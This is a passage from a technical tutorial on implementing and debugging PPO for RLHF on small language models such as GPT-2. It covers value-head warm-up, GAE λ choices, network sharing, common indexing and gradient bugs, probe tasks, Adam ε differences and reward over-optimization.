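In the long-reasoning experiments, PPO performed poorly without warm-up. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with seven changes to PPO, then removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Removing warm-up lowered the score to 11, the largest drop of the seven, and ordinary PPO scored 5. The run without warm-up and the ordinary PPO run both started the value network from a reward model, so the result shows that warm-up repairs a bad start,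 but not how much it would help a head that starts at zero.

Yuan and colleagues found that the warm-up loss first dropped fast, which they interpret as the predictions reaching the right range, and then fell slowly as the network learned which tokens led to good answers. The policy's later AIME accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 warm-up steps, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. They attribute the decline at 150 to overfitting, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was almost the same at 100 and 150 steps, so the difference may be noise.

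For a GPT-2 exercise, setting the value head's bias to the mean score achieves most of what the first phase does. A fuller warm-up samples a few hundred completions from the starting model, sums the rewards from each token to the end, and fits the head to these sums by least squares. If the policy shares the transformer, the transformer has to stay frozen, or the warm-up will change the policy before PPO begins. It also helps to measure explained variance on held-out completions, because a head with 769 parameters can fit the scores of 256 completions without learning anything general.

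### Separate λ values for the policy and the value head

Yuan and colleagues name a second cause of PPO's collapse, the shrinking value targets described above. To fix this, they compute GAE twice, with λ = 1 for the value targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. At λ = 1 the target is the sum of the remaining rewards, so errors in the value head don't affect it. These sums are noisier, but training with a squared-error loss averages the noise out. Noise does more harm to the policy gradient, so the advantages keep the smaller λ.

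They call the combination of this change and warm-up VC-PPO. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its results on three of four benchmark measures are identical to those of a run from another experiment in the paper, which used λ = 1 for both the policy and the value network. The row therefore seems to show that λ = 1 hurts the policy rather than that λ = 0.95 hurts the value network. In that other experiment, policy λ values of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 gave 34.3, 41.3 and 41.9 percent. *VAPO*, by contrast, reports a drop from 60 to 33 without separate λ values and attributes it to the shrinking reward signal.

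Subtracting the value prediction made before each token adds no bias to the policy gradient, but the later predictions that GAE mixes in when λ is below 1 can. Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any value function in the policy's advantages adds no bias, though their own account of the length collapse depends on bias from those later predictions.

*VAPO* goes further and sets the policy's λ according to the length $l$ of each completion:

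$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

At λ = 0.95, the reward reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The formula λ = 1 − 1/(αl) instead sets λ from the response length l in tokens. Setting α = 0.05 is unsuitable for students working with short responses. It gives λ = 0.95 at 400 tokens, but 0.62 at 53 tokens, 0.17 at 24, and a negative number below 20. Shen and colleagues use the same formula with α = 1.5, which gives 0.97 at 24 tokens and 0.99 at 53.

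Little of this is essential for short completions. In a 24-token completion, 31 percent of the reward still reaches the first token, which is a usable signal, and the value head needs only a few rollouts to make up the rest. The long-reasoning runs also differ from RLHF because they have no KL penalty and only two possible scores. Using λ = 1 for the value targets is still a reasonable default, since it takes one extra line of code and removes a source of error. The policy's λ can stay at 0.95. The InternLM2 Technical Report found higher rewards with 0.99, so that is a sensible second value to try.

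### Sharing the transformer or keeping it separate

The 2019 code attaches the value head to the policy, so both use the same transformer. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function its own network because, in the shared version, early value updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy. They cite an ablation in their appendix as support.

The interference follows from the gradient. For a linear head with weights $w$ and hidden state $h$, the prediction is $w^\top h$. If the prediction error against the target is $\epsilon$, the squared-error loss has these gradients:

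$$\nabla_w \ell = \epsilon\,h, \qquad \nabla_h \ell = \epsilon\,w$$

The gradient of the value loss also flows through the value head into the transformer. If the head's weights start out random, this gradient pushes the hidden states in a random direction, and the push is large at first because the value error is large. If the weights start at zero, the gradient into the transformer is zero on the first step, so the head starts to learn before it disturbs the policy. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained language models to use search tools, used one transformer for both the policy and the value head. Without warm-up, its 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The paper attributes the drop to early random gradients that corrupted the shared weights, damage the policy then had to unlearn.

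*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early result on sharing. It tests two versions that use LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. In one version, the policy and the value function have separate adapters on the same frozen model, and in the other they share a single set. GPT-4 compared the outputs of all the paper's methods, and the table gives each version's average win rate.

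| Model | Shared adapters | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters, four datasets | 46.5% | 55.5% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters, two datasets | 47.5% | 52.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO with shared adapters did slightly worse than the starting model's 48.5 percent win rate. Most of its gap with separate adapters came from summarization (43.1 against 61.6 percent) and Stack Exchange questions (40.4 against 55.4), while on assistant dialogues the shared version was ahead by a point. Sharing reduced memory only from 71.1 to 67.9 gigabytes at the same batch size, but it cut the time per sample from 6.5 to 5.0 seconds. Santacroce and colleagues speculate that sharing makes PPO less stable. A single small adapter may also lack the capacity to serve as both policy and value function, which would be less of a problem for a fully trainable transformer.

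GPT-2 is small enough for a student to train separate policy and value networks. Weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages take 16 bytes per parameter in float32, so a second 124-million-parameter network needs about 2 gigabytes before activations. A second 1-billion-parameter Pythia needs 16 gigabytes, which makes sharing one network more attractive. A compromise that takes little extra memory is to share the network but detach the hidden states before they enter the value head. The value loss then can't update the policy's weights, but the value head can only use the features the policy already computes.

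If the policy and value head share a transformer, the value coefficient $c$ sets how strongly the value loss affects the transformer's updates. The right $c$ depends on the reward scale, because advantage whitening removes that scale from the policy loss but not from the value loss. Multiplying all rewards by $k$ multiplies a fitted head's weights and errors by $k$, so the value loss's gradient into the transformer grows by a factor of $k^2$. For example, if the reward is the number of full stops in a 24-token response, switching to a percentage of tokens multiplies the reward by about 4.2 and this gradient by about 17. With separate networks, $c$ hardly matters, because Adam cancels a constant factor in the loss. The 2024 reproduction used $c = 0.1$ with separate networks, so that value is no guide for a shared model.

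The value network's learning rate matters more when the network is separate from the policy. Yuan and colleagues set it to twice the policy's rate, Zheng and colleagues to about three times, and InternLM2's team and Shen and colleagues to five times, so that the value predictions could keep up with the changing policy.

Gradient clipping, which caps the combined norm of all gradients, can also link the two losses. In Shen and colleagues' value network, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99 percent of the squared gradient norm during the first 10 updates. A cap of 1 took effect on 99.7 percent of updates and a cap of 10 on 12.5 percent, though the final loss was the same with both. In a shared model, clipping would shrink the policy's gradient along with the head's, so logging the two norms separately is useful.

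### Values misaligned by one token

The output in column $j$ depends on the token in that column, so the prediction made before the token is in column $j-1$. The correct slice is therefore `values[:, :-1]`. The slice `values[:, 1:]` has the same shape but pairs each token with a prediction that depends on that token.

Suppose the policy chooses between two final tokens with equal probability, and they lead to scores of 1 and 0. The correct prediction before the choice is 0.5, so the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. A misaligned head learns to predict 1 after one token and 0 after the other, so both advantages become zero. The same happens on average at earlier tokens, so the policy learns less as the value head becomes more accurate.

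When values are misaligned with tokens, the training curves are misleading. The policy improves early in training because the value head is still poor, then progress slows while the value loss falls and explained variance looks excellent. Replacing the value output in each column with the column's number tests the alignment directly. If prompts are padded to 64 columns, numbered from 0, the stored value for the first completion token must be 63.

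### Bootstrapping past the end of a completion

After the last token there is no more reward, so the next value in GAE has to be zero. Code that uses the value head's output instead of zero adds an arbitrary number to the final reward. If the value network is a copy of the reward model, its output at the EOS token is the score itself, so the code counts the score twice. In the summary above, the score is 0.65, so the EOS token's advantage becomes 0.65 + 0.65 − 0.24 = 1.06 instead of 0.41.

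Using the predicted value of the next state is a bug when a completion reaches the length limit, because the program scores the text as it stands and nothing follows. Students who have trained agents on games may add this bug on purpose, since the same method is correct when a time limit interrupts a game that would have gone on.

This function sets everything outside the completion to zero before it starts, which takes care of the boundary:

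```python
@torch.no_grad()
def gae(rewards, values, mask, lam):        # all (B, L-1), gamma = 1
    rewards, values = rewards * mask, values * mask
    adv = torch.zeros_like(values)
    next_value = next_adv = torch.zeros_like(values[:, 0])
    for t in reversed(range(values.shape[1])):
        delta = rewards[:, t] + next_value - values[:, t]
        next_adv = (delta + lam * next_adv) * mask[:, t]
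        next_value = values[:, t]
        adv[:, t] = next_adv
    return adv, adv + values                # advantages, value targets
```

The function should return advantages of 0.253, 0.108 and 0.055 for the example from the first section, which has rewards of 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305 and predictions of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. Adding prompt columns on the left or padding on the right must not change these advantages. Calling the function again with `lam=1` gives the separate value targets.

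### Targets that carry gradients

The first line of the function, `torch.no_grad()`, prevents another bug. The value targets contain the old predictions, so without this line, training can also lower the value loss by moving the targets. At λ = 0, for example, the loss would pull each prediction and the next one toward each other, although the later one should stay fixed because it is based on more of the text.

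If advantages carry gradients, the policy loss also trains the value head. The loss falls when advantages rise, and the easiest way to raise an advantage is to lower the value prediction subtracted from it, so the value head learns to underestimate returns.

PyTorch usually raises an error for both mistakes when a rollout has more than one optimizer step, because the second backward pass needs a computation graph that the first has already freed. With a single step per rollout, it raises no error. Checking that `targets.requires_grad` and `advantages.requires_grad` are both false detects the mistakes in either case.

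### Value clipping at the wrong scale

The 2024 reproduction uses a clipping range of 0.2 for both the probability ratio and the value predictions. The ratio has no units, so 0.2 is always a 20 percent change, but the value range is in units of reward, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores.

Suppose the old prediction is 0 and the target is 4.5, the score of one summary in the Huang and colleagues paper. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped error, so the loss uses the clipped error, whose gradient is zero. The prediction can therefore move by only about 0.2 per rollout and needs about 23 rollouts to reach the target. That is negligible in a run of 1,950 rollouts but nearly half of a classroom run of 50. The problem shows up as a straight upward line in the plot of the mean prediction.

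When the reward is the share of tokens that are full stops, scores lie between 0 and 1 and typical completions differ by about 0.05, so the same setting almost never takes effect. Engstrom and colleagues found no clear benefit from value clipping on simulated robots, and VC-PPO omits it from the value loss. A first implementation can also omit it. If a student wants to keep it for comparison with OpenAI's code, the clipping range should be a fraction of the scores' standard deviation, and the program should log how often clipping takes effect.

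## Finding a bug when nothing crashes

Each mistake described so far has its own test, but a student rarely knows which one to run. The program finishes with a flat or oddly steep reward curve, and the fault could be in any of a dozen places. It makes sense to start with checks that take seconds and leave full training runs until last, because they are slow and provide little information about where the fault is.

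### Why the reward curve is weak evidence

A policy can improve despite a bug. In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues report an apparent bug in OpenAI's original code. The program ran on eight GPUs and gave each process its own random seed for sampling, but every process shuffled the prompts with the same seed. The eight processes may therefore have worked through the same prompts, but the reward still went up.

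A policy can also barely improve when the code is sound, which might be mistaken for a bug in PPO. djdumpling, a blog that documents a from-scratch GPT-2 implementation, describes six runs that rewarded negative movie reviews. Over 200 rollouts, the mean reward rose by about 0.10 in five of them and by about 0.65 in the sixth. The sixth run used the same code, but with a KL coefficient of 1.0 instead of 2.5 and a larger bonus for varied output.

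Andy Jones's essay *Debugging RL, Without the Agonizing Pain*, which AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends, explains why an error is hard to locate from the curves. The policy generates its own training data, so a mistake in the advantages soon changes the completions, the scores and the value targets, and every curve looks wrong at once. Jones also observes that people tend to blame the hyperparameters first, when the usual cause is a bug. Tuning can hide a bug. WalkingLabs' *PPO-RLHF*, a course page with a table of symptoms and fixes, suggests a higher β and a lower learning rate for garbled output. Both changes would also stabilize a run with a broken completion mask, without repairing the mask.

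Like the reward, the policy loss is a poor guide. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that the loss can fluctuate while the model improves. With whitened advantages and per-token averaging, the loss starts at exactly zero on every rollout, because every ratio is 1 and the advantages average zero. A loss that resets this way can't show long-term progress, although Lambert lists a decreasing policy loss as a sign of health.

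### Checks that need no training

The easiest test is to trace one short completion from text to loss. Huang and colleagues give log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690 under the original GPT-2 for the completion ", he would" after the prompt "usually". A student's function should return the same three numbers, with or without left padding. The student can check the later stages against the worked example in the first section, whose advantages are 0.253, 0.108 and 0.055.

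To check the loss, a student can set the three probability ratios by hand to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.7. With a clipping range of 0.2 and no whitening, the clipped objectives for the three tokens are 0.304, 0.108 and 0.039, so the mean policy loss is −0.150. The first token should have no gradient because its ratio is above 1.2. If a number is wrong, the error is between that stage and the last one that matched.

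If all the numbers match, the arithmetic for the token shift, rewards, GAE and clipping is right for a single completion. The code could still match one completion with another's data or mishandle unequal lengths. Adding a second, longer completion to the batch tests for most of these errors.

An early version of the implementation in djdumpling copied the final score to every token and then ran GAE. For a 24-token completion, the copied rewards sum to 24 times the score, which this hand check would have revealed before any training. Instead, the value loss exploded, the entropy collapsed, and the policy wrote strings of "good" and "one" that the sentiment classifier scored at about 0.95. The post attributes the failure to GAE being a poor match for short texts with a single reward, and replaces it with a one-step estimate. But the replacement also put the score on the last token only, so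 it's unclear which change helped. The post lists zero reward on the earlier tokens as something to test later.

Before the first update, the probability ratios should be 1 and the log-ratios to the reference model should be 0, so these are the next values to check. In advice for a large-scale training framework, RedAI Infra recommends checking that the policy's and reference model's log-probabilities are exactly equal at the first step. It attributes small differences mainly to GPU routines that don't return identical results each time.

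Another check is whether, at temperature 1 with no truncation, the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens matches the average entropy computed from the full logits, apart from sampling noise. A lower sampled value suggests that some setting is still sharpening or truncating the distribution. Hugging Face's trainer logs both quantities, but it sums the sampled one over each completion and averages the other, so a student has to divide the first by the number of tokens. Students training on several GPUs can also print one completion from each process. If the completions are identical, the processes share a sampling seed, and the batch has fewer distinct completions than its nominal size.

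Passing these checks rules out most mismatches between sampling, scoring and the stored arrays, but not a reversed sign in the KL penalty.

### A reward with a known best answer

Jones recommends probe environments, which are tiny tasks that depend on only a few parts of the program and have an obvious correct result. The simplest one has a single possible action and a constant reward of 1, so only the value function can be wrong. The equivalent for a language model is to freeze the policy, give every completion a score of 1 and turn off the KL penalty. The value head should learn to predict 1 at every completion token. If it doesn't, the fault is in the value targets, the value loss or the optimizer. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* likewise begins with a check that the implementation has solved small problems with known optimal returns.

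AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments* provides ready-made versions for language models, in order of difficulty:

| Task | Correct answer | What a failure suggests, if earlier tasks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, "11" | Always 3 | Wrong sign, unshifted logits, or no policy gradient |
| One digit from 1 to 3 | Remainder after dividing by 3, plus 1 | Scores paired with the wrong prompts, or a prompt the model can't see |
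| Two digits from 1 to 3 | The same rule applied to their sum | Part of the prompt missing, or too little training |
| Moves along a line | Reach a target given only at the start | Lost context between turns |

The last column is an inference from how the tasks work. In the second and third tasks, a policy that ignores the prompt is right a third of the time. In the third, reading only one of the two digits doesn't help, because the unread digit leaves all three answers equally likely. An accuracy stuck near 33 percent suggests a problem with how the policy reads the prompt, while a lower accuracy suggests that the policy isn't learning to answer with one of the three digits.

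Before using such a task, a student should measure how often the starting model answers correctly. If it does so 0.1 percent of the time, a batch of 256 completions has a 77 percent chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the model learns nothing from the batch even if the code is correct.

One-token answers barely test GAE. A useful extension is to generate 24 tokens and give a score of 1 if the first token is a 3 and 0 otherwise. The value head should then learn to predict the score once the first token is in its input, and the advantages of the remaining tokens should shrink toward zero. If the one-token task works and this one doesn't, the bug is probably in GAE, the placement of the score or the alignment of the values.

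A fixed-answer task can also test the KL penalty, because the best policy has a closed form. If the starting model gives the target token a probability of $p_0$ and the target earns a score of 1, the best final probability for a one-token completion is

$$p^* = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}$$

With $p_0 = 0.05$ and β = 0.5, common errors lead to different results:

| Program | Final probability of the target |
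|---|---|
| Correct | 28% |
| KL penalty counted twice | 13% |
| KL penalty missing, or with the wrong sign | nearly 100% |
| Score divided by its standard deviation at every rollout | nearly 100% |

The reward rises in all four cases, so only the final level distinguishes them. Settling near 28 percent is much stronger evidence that the implementation is correct than a rising reward alone.

### One run without a penalty and one with a huge one

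The next test returns to the real task with a simple reward. It consists of two runs, one with β = 0 and one with β at perhaps a hundred times its usual value. Without the KL penalty, the score should climb quickly and the text should become incoherent. With the very large penalty, the policy should stay close to the reference model and the score should hardly change.

| Run at β = 0 | Run at very high β | Interpretation |
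|---|---|---|
| Score and KL rise | Score flat, KL low | Reward and penalty both work; search for β in between |
| Score and KL rise | KL keeps rising | The penalty has the wrong sign or doesn't reach the policy |
| Score and KL flat | Score and KL flat | The policy gets no gradient, or the learning rate is too low |
| Score flat, KL rises | Any result | The policy moves, but the reward doesn't guide it |

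Both runs are necessary because a program that never updates the policy would pass the high-β test. A stricter version of that test starts from the final weights of the β = 0 run, keeps the original reference model and sets every score to zero. If the penalty works, the KL divergence must fall.

The divergence won't stay at zero even in a correct high-β run. On the first rollout every penalty is zero, so the score alone determines the advantages, and whitening scales them to their usual size regardless of β. The policy therefore takes a normal first step, and the penalty pulls it back afterwards. A high β also makes the rewards large, which increases the value loss. If the value head shares the policy's transformer, detaching the hidden states for this test prevents that loss from updating the policy.

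The program has to log the KL divergence before multiplying it by the coefficient β. In djdumpling's code, the variable `kl` holds the KL divergence times β, and the early-stopping rule compares this product with a fixed threshold. Halving β therefore lets the KL divergence grow twice as large before the rule takes effect, and at β = 0 the logged value would be zero however far the policy drifted.

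### Several seeds, then the learned reward

Once the short tests pass, differences between random seeds become the main obstacle to interpreting a run. Repeating a run with the same seed checks whether the program is reproducible, but it takes several seeds to see how much the result depends on luck. In the 2024 summarization runs by Huang and colleagues, two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies went badly wrong with the same code and settings as the other two. If half of all runs fail this way, a student who tries one seed has a 50 percent chance of missing the problem, and trying three seeds lowers that to 12.5 percent. The true failure rate could be far from half, though, because two failures in four runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7 to 93 percent.

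If every seed fails the same way, the cause is probably in the code or the settings. If only some fail, the run may be close to the edge of stability, and comparing the logs of a good and a bad seed shows which quantity changed first. Small batches can increase the variation between seeds. Lambert notes that the gradient's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, and considers larger batches more effective than most tuning.

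The learned reward comes last because it adds errors that no change to PPO can fix. Hugging Face suggests scoring extreme cases first, such as an obviously positive review and an obviously negative one. The test should also include repeated words. djdumpling's classifier gave a high score to "good one good one", and PPO trained the model to produce it. Scoring that text before training would have revealed the problem.

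The score can also depend mostly on the prompt, so that the policy can't control most of the variation. Hugging Face suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone. To check whether this is needed, a student can sample several completions for each prompt and compare the spread of scores within prompts with the spread between prompts.

If the program passes every earlier test and fails only this one, the bug is probably in how it reads or scales the reward model's output, or in the reward model itself.

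### From symptom to next test

The table lists symptoms a student might see on the dashboard, with possible causes and suggested tests. Many of the causes appeared in earlier sections, and each test takes less compute than another full run.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| KL exactly 0 after several updates | Reference model shares the policy's weights; policy has no gradient | Score one sentence with both models before and after an update |
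| KL below 0 over many rollouts | Sampling settings missing from the log-probabilities; reversed subtraction | Compare the stored log-probabilities with the sampler's |
| KL climbs without slowing | β too small for the reward scale; penalty missing or reversed; learning rate too high | Run with a very high β |
| Clip fraction exactly 0 | One optimizer step per rollout (harmless); old log-probabilities refreshed; tiny learning rate | Check whether the ratios spread out after one step |
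| Clip fraction above 50% | Learning rate too high; outdated old policy; dropout; 16-bit rounding | Check the ratios before the first step of a later rollout |
| Entropy drops close to 0 | β too small; truncated sampling; a reward that one repeated phrase satisfies | Read samples, then sample at temperature 1 without truncation |
| Value loss never falls | Wrong targets; value clipping too tight; learning rate too low | Freeze the policy and give every completion a score of 1 |
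| Value loss explodes | Score copied to every token; rewards too large | Sum each completion's rewards and compare with its score |
| Completions steadily lengthen or shorten | Score in the wrong column; EOS missing from the loss; poor value predictions; a reward that depends on length | Warm up the value head, then give every completion the same score |
| Reward flat, KL low | β too large; learning rate too low; no policy gradient | Run with β = 0 |
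| Reward flat, KL rising | Scores paired with the wrong completions; misaligned mask or values | Run a fixed-answer task |
| Reward swings widely | Small batches; learning rate too high | Use four times as many completions per rollout |
| Reward rises, samples get worse | Over-optimization | Score the samples with a second reward model |

Giving every completion the same score helps find the cause of length drift because the task reward then favors no particular length. If length still drifts in one direction, the cause is in the code or the KL penalty, and setting β to 0 shows which. If the constant score stops the drift, the real reward probably favors longer or shorter text.

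Lambert gives typical values for a healthy run and labels them as illustrative. The KL divergence rises gradually to between 2 and 5, and a value above 10 is a warning. The clip fraction stays between 5 and 30 percent, entropy falls slowly, and response length is stable or grows slightly. Hugging Face accepts a KL divergence of up to 10. Both limits are given without a response length, although a divergence of 10 averages 0.42 per token over a 24-token movie review and 0.01 over a 1,000-token answer.

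Correct runs can fall far outside these ranges. In the exercise that counts full stops, the best policy at β = 0.15 has a KL divergence of about 2.8 per token, or 68 over 24 tokens, which is nearly seven times the warning level. The ranges help you decide which curve to look at first, but a run of trusted code on the same task is a much better standard.

### Comparing with a reference run: the Adam case

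Huang and colleagues used such a comparison in 2023 to find a difference that checking the PPO formulas would not have revealed. They ran OpenAI's original TensorFlow program and saved its prompts, completions and rewards, along with its metrics for the first two epochs. Then they trained their PyTorch version on the saved data. Because the text and rewards were identical, sampling noise and the reward model could not explain a difference in the metrics, so the cause had to be in the scoring of tokens, the losses or the optimizer.

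The PyTorch version changed the policy much more. Huang and colleagues then replaced PyTorch's Adam optimizer with their own version that followed TensorFlow's formula, and the gap almost disappeared:

| Metric | OpenAI's code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.0046 | 0.020 | 0.0052 |
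| Variance of the change in log-probability | 0.00072 | 0.0047 | 0.00073 |
| Mean ratio | 1.005 | 1.011 | 1.004 |
| Smallest and largest ratio | 0.74, 1.23 | 0.40, 1.81 | 0.73, 1.25 |

The mean ratio would hardly have attracted attention, because it differed by less than 0.01 and Hugging Face advises watching for values such as 2.0 or 0.1. The KL divergence, however, differed by a factor of six.

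The two optimizers differ in where they add ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $m_t$, and of its square, $v_t$. Both start at zero, so the formula corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps so far. (These β's are decay rates and have nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) PyTorch adds ε after correcting $v_t$, and TensorFlow adds it before. With a learning rate of α, the updates are

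$$\text{PyTorch: } \frac{\alpha\, m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \frac{\alpha\, m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

If a weight's gradient stays at $g$, the PyTorch update simplifies to $\alpha g/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ and the TensorFlow update to $\alpha g/(|g|+\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t})$. With the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999, TensorFlow's ε is effectively 32 times as large on the first step, 3.2 times on the hundredth and 1.3 times on the thousandth.

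A large ε in Adam mainly shrinks the updates to weights with small gradients. With ε at $10^{-5}$ and a gradient of $10^{-3}$, the first step is 99 percent of the learning rate in PyTorch and 76 percent in TensorFlow. With a gradient of $10^{-5}$, the first step is 50 percent in PyTorch and 3 percent in TensorFlow. At the start of training, PyTorch's version therefore changes many weights that OpenAI's TensorFlow version barely changes.

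For the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the two optimizers led to roughly similar performance despite the gap in early metrics. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much larger spikes in the score and the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one sentiment run. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the larger model was affected more, beyond pointing to its more aggressive early updates.

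One plausible reason is that a larger model spreads its gradient over more weights. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many weights as the smaller model, so if the total gradient norm were the same, a typical weight's gradient would be about 3.5 times smaller. More weights would then fall in the range where TensorFlow's ε shrinks their updates and PyTorch's doesn't. Steps of a given size also add up to a larger change in the output when a network has more weights. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A first test would be to count the gradients below about $3\times10^{-4}$ on the first step in both models.

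To match OpenAI's optimizer, a student can keep PyTorch's Adam and set `eps` to $10^{-5}/\sqrt{1-0.999^t}$ before step $t$. This is probably unnecessary for GPT-2. The 2024 summarization runs are listed as using AdamW, a variant of Adam, with an ε of $10^{-5}$ at every size, and their larger models did better than the smaller ones. A lower learning rate may have made the early steps less harmful.

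The method is useful beyond this optimizer, and training libraries now support it directly. vLLM's documentation describes vime, a program that can save its rollouts and run generation or training alone, so that training always receives the same input. inclusionAI's *Debugging Guide* recommends debugging a new algorithm on pre-generated data, as one would debug supervised training. In a classroom exercise, one `torch.save` call per rollout is enough. Repeating an update on the saved batch also quickly tests a suspected fix, because any change in the metrics must come from the edited code or from nondeterministic arithmetic.

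Huang and colleagues released the checkpoints and training logs of their 2024 runs for four seeds at each model size, and Hugging Face published the log of a complete 1-billion-parameter run. A student who uses the same models and settings can compare training curves with these logs from the first rollout instead of waiting for the final result.

### When the optimizer has done its job

Hugging Face says the reward after the KL penalty is the ultimate objective and should keep rising if training works as intended. It kept rising in the two over-optimized 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues, even though GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20 percent of the time.

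The KL divergence had reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this is at least 0.9 and 1.6 per token. At 1.6, the sampled tokens were on average about five times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on the validation data, so the policies had to raise their scores by roughly 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations to offset the penalties, and they raised them by more than that. In the samples, the policy had dropped the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

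The unreadable summary resulted from a flaw in the objective, although it looked like the product of a bug in the tokenizer or the decoding code. A weak reward model gave high scores to text unlike its training data, and the penalty was too small to outweigh them. The same program worked with larger models and with two other seeds, and the objective rose as it should. Nothing in PPO favors a readable summary with a lower reward.

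Other measurements support this explanation. The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with human choices on 63 percent of the validation pairs, compared with 69 percent for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. They agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 percent of the time, while the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached 73 and 77 percent. The 40 percent is strange because random choices would agree half the time, and a model that usually agrees with people should do better than that against a reasonable judge. Huang and colleagues take it to mean that the small models learned a different set of preferences. A mistake in the comparison, such as swapped labels for some seeds, would also have to be ruled out.

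A weak reward model doesn't always lead to over-optimization. Hugging Face's run used a 1-billion-parameter reward model that Huang and colleagues had released, and its judge preferred most of the resulting summaries. The two results aren't directly comparable because the judges and some settings differed, but they suggest that over-optimization at this size depends partly on luck.

To tell over-optimization from a coding error, a student can save samples throughout training and score them again with a larger reward model. If the small model's scores keep rising while the larger model's scores fall, PPO is exploiting errors that the larger model doesn't share. The remedies are a higher β, an earlier stop or a better reward model. If both scores rise while readers like the text less, the two models may share a flaw, since Huang and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same comparisons.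 Reading ten samples at each checkpoint takes less effort than either test and would have revealed the missing spaces at once.

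## Does debugging PPO build research-engineering judgment?

A student can find many of these bugs by working through a list of symptoms and tests. Research problems seldom come with such a list, so teachers who assign PPO from scratch usually hope the student also develops judgment about training runs that will be useful with other methods. Practitioners disagree about whether this happens, and hardly anyone has measured it.

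### What judgment looks like in practice

Judgment is easier to test if it is defined by things a student does, such as predicting results. Before a run starts, the student writes down how a change will affect a particular curve and how likely that outcome is. The Brier score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A student who gives an 80 percent chance that the KL divergence will fall scores 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

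A student with good judgment also picks the test that best separates the remaining explanations. Suppose the reward is flat, the KL divergence is low, and three causes seem equally likely. The uncertainty is then the base-2 logarithm of 3, or about 1.58 bits. A test's value is how much it reduces that uncertainty on average.

| Test | β too large | Learning rate too low | No policy gradient | Information | Cost |
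|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with a new seed | Flat | Flat | Flat | 0 bits | A full run |
| Set β to 0 | Learns | Flat | Flat | 0.92 bits | A full run |
| Measure the policy loss's gradient | Nonzero | Nonzero | Zero | 0.92 bits | Seconds |

Measuring the gradient is as informative as setting β to 0, which takes thousands of times more compute. Running a new seed takes as much compute as the β test but doesn't distinguish between the three causes.

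Distrust of a good curve is harder to observe, because nothing prompts it. A student shows it by reading samples from a run whose reward is rising, or by asking why a small change helped so much. Knowing when to stop is visible in which details the student chooses not to pursue. Matching TensorFlow's version of Adam was worthwhile for a team reproducing OpenAI's curves, but it would be a poor use of a week in a GPT-2 exercise.

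A student who remembers that padding with EOS can hide the real EOS will fix that bug in a minute, but this shows memory more than judgment. A fair test of judgment therefore needs a program the student hasn't seen, with bugs no one has described to them.

### What practitioners report

The most detailed account is Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). Rahtz rebuilt a 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind system, a precursor of RLHF for language models, that trained game-playing agents on human comparisons of short video clips. He planned three months of spare-time work and needed about eight. Getting the system to work in even a simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Cloud computing cost about $850 and included 442 GPU hours.

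One bug took a couple of months to find. The program fed observations into two training loops, one for the policy and one for the model that predicted rewards, and Rahtz had forgotten to normalize them in the second. The reward predictor's accuracy looked fine throughout. The clue was that giving the agent the difference between successive frames improved training far more than it should have in such a simple environment. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the constant background, so the improvement suggested that the scale of the inputs was wrong. Rahtz was tempted to keep the new features and move on, and credits the discovery to asking why they helped.

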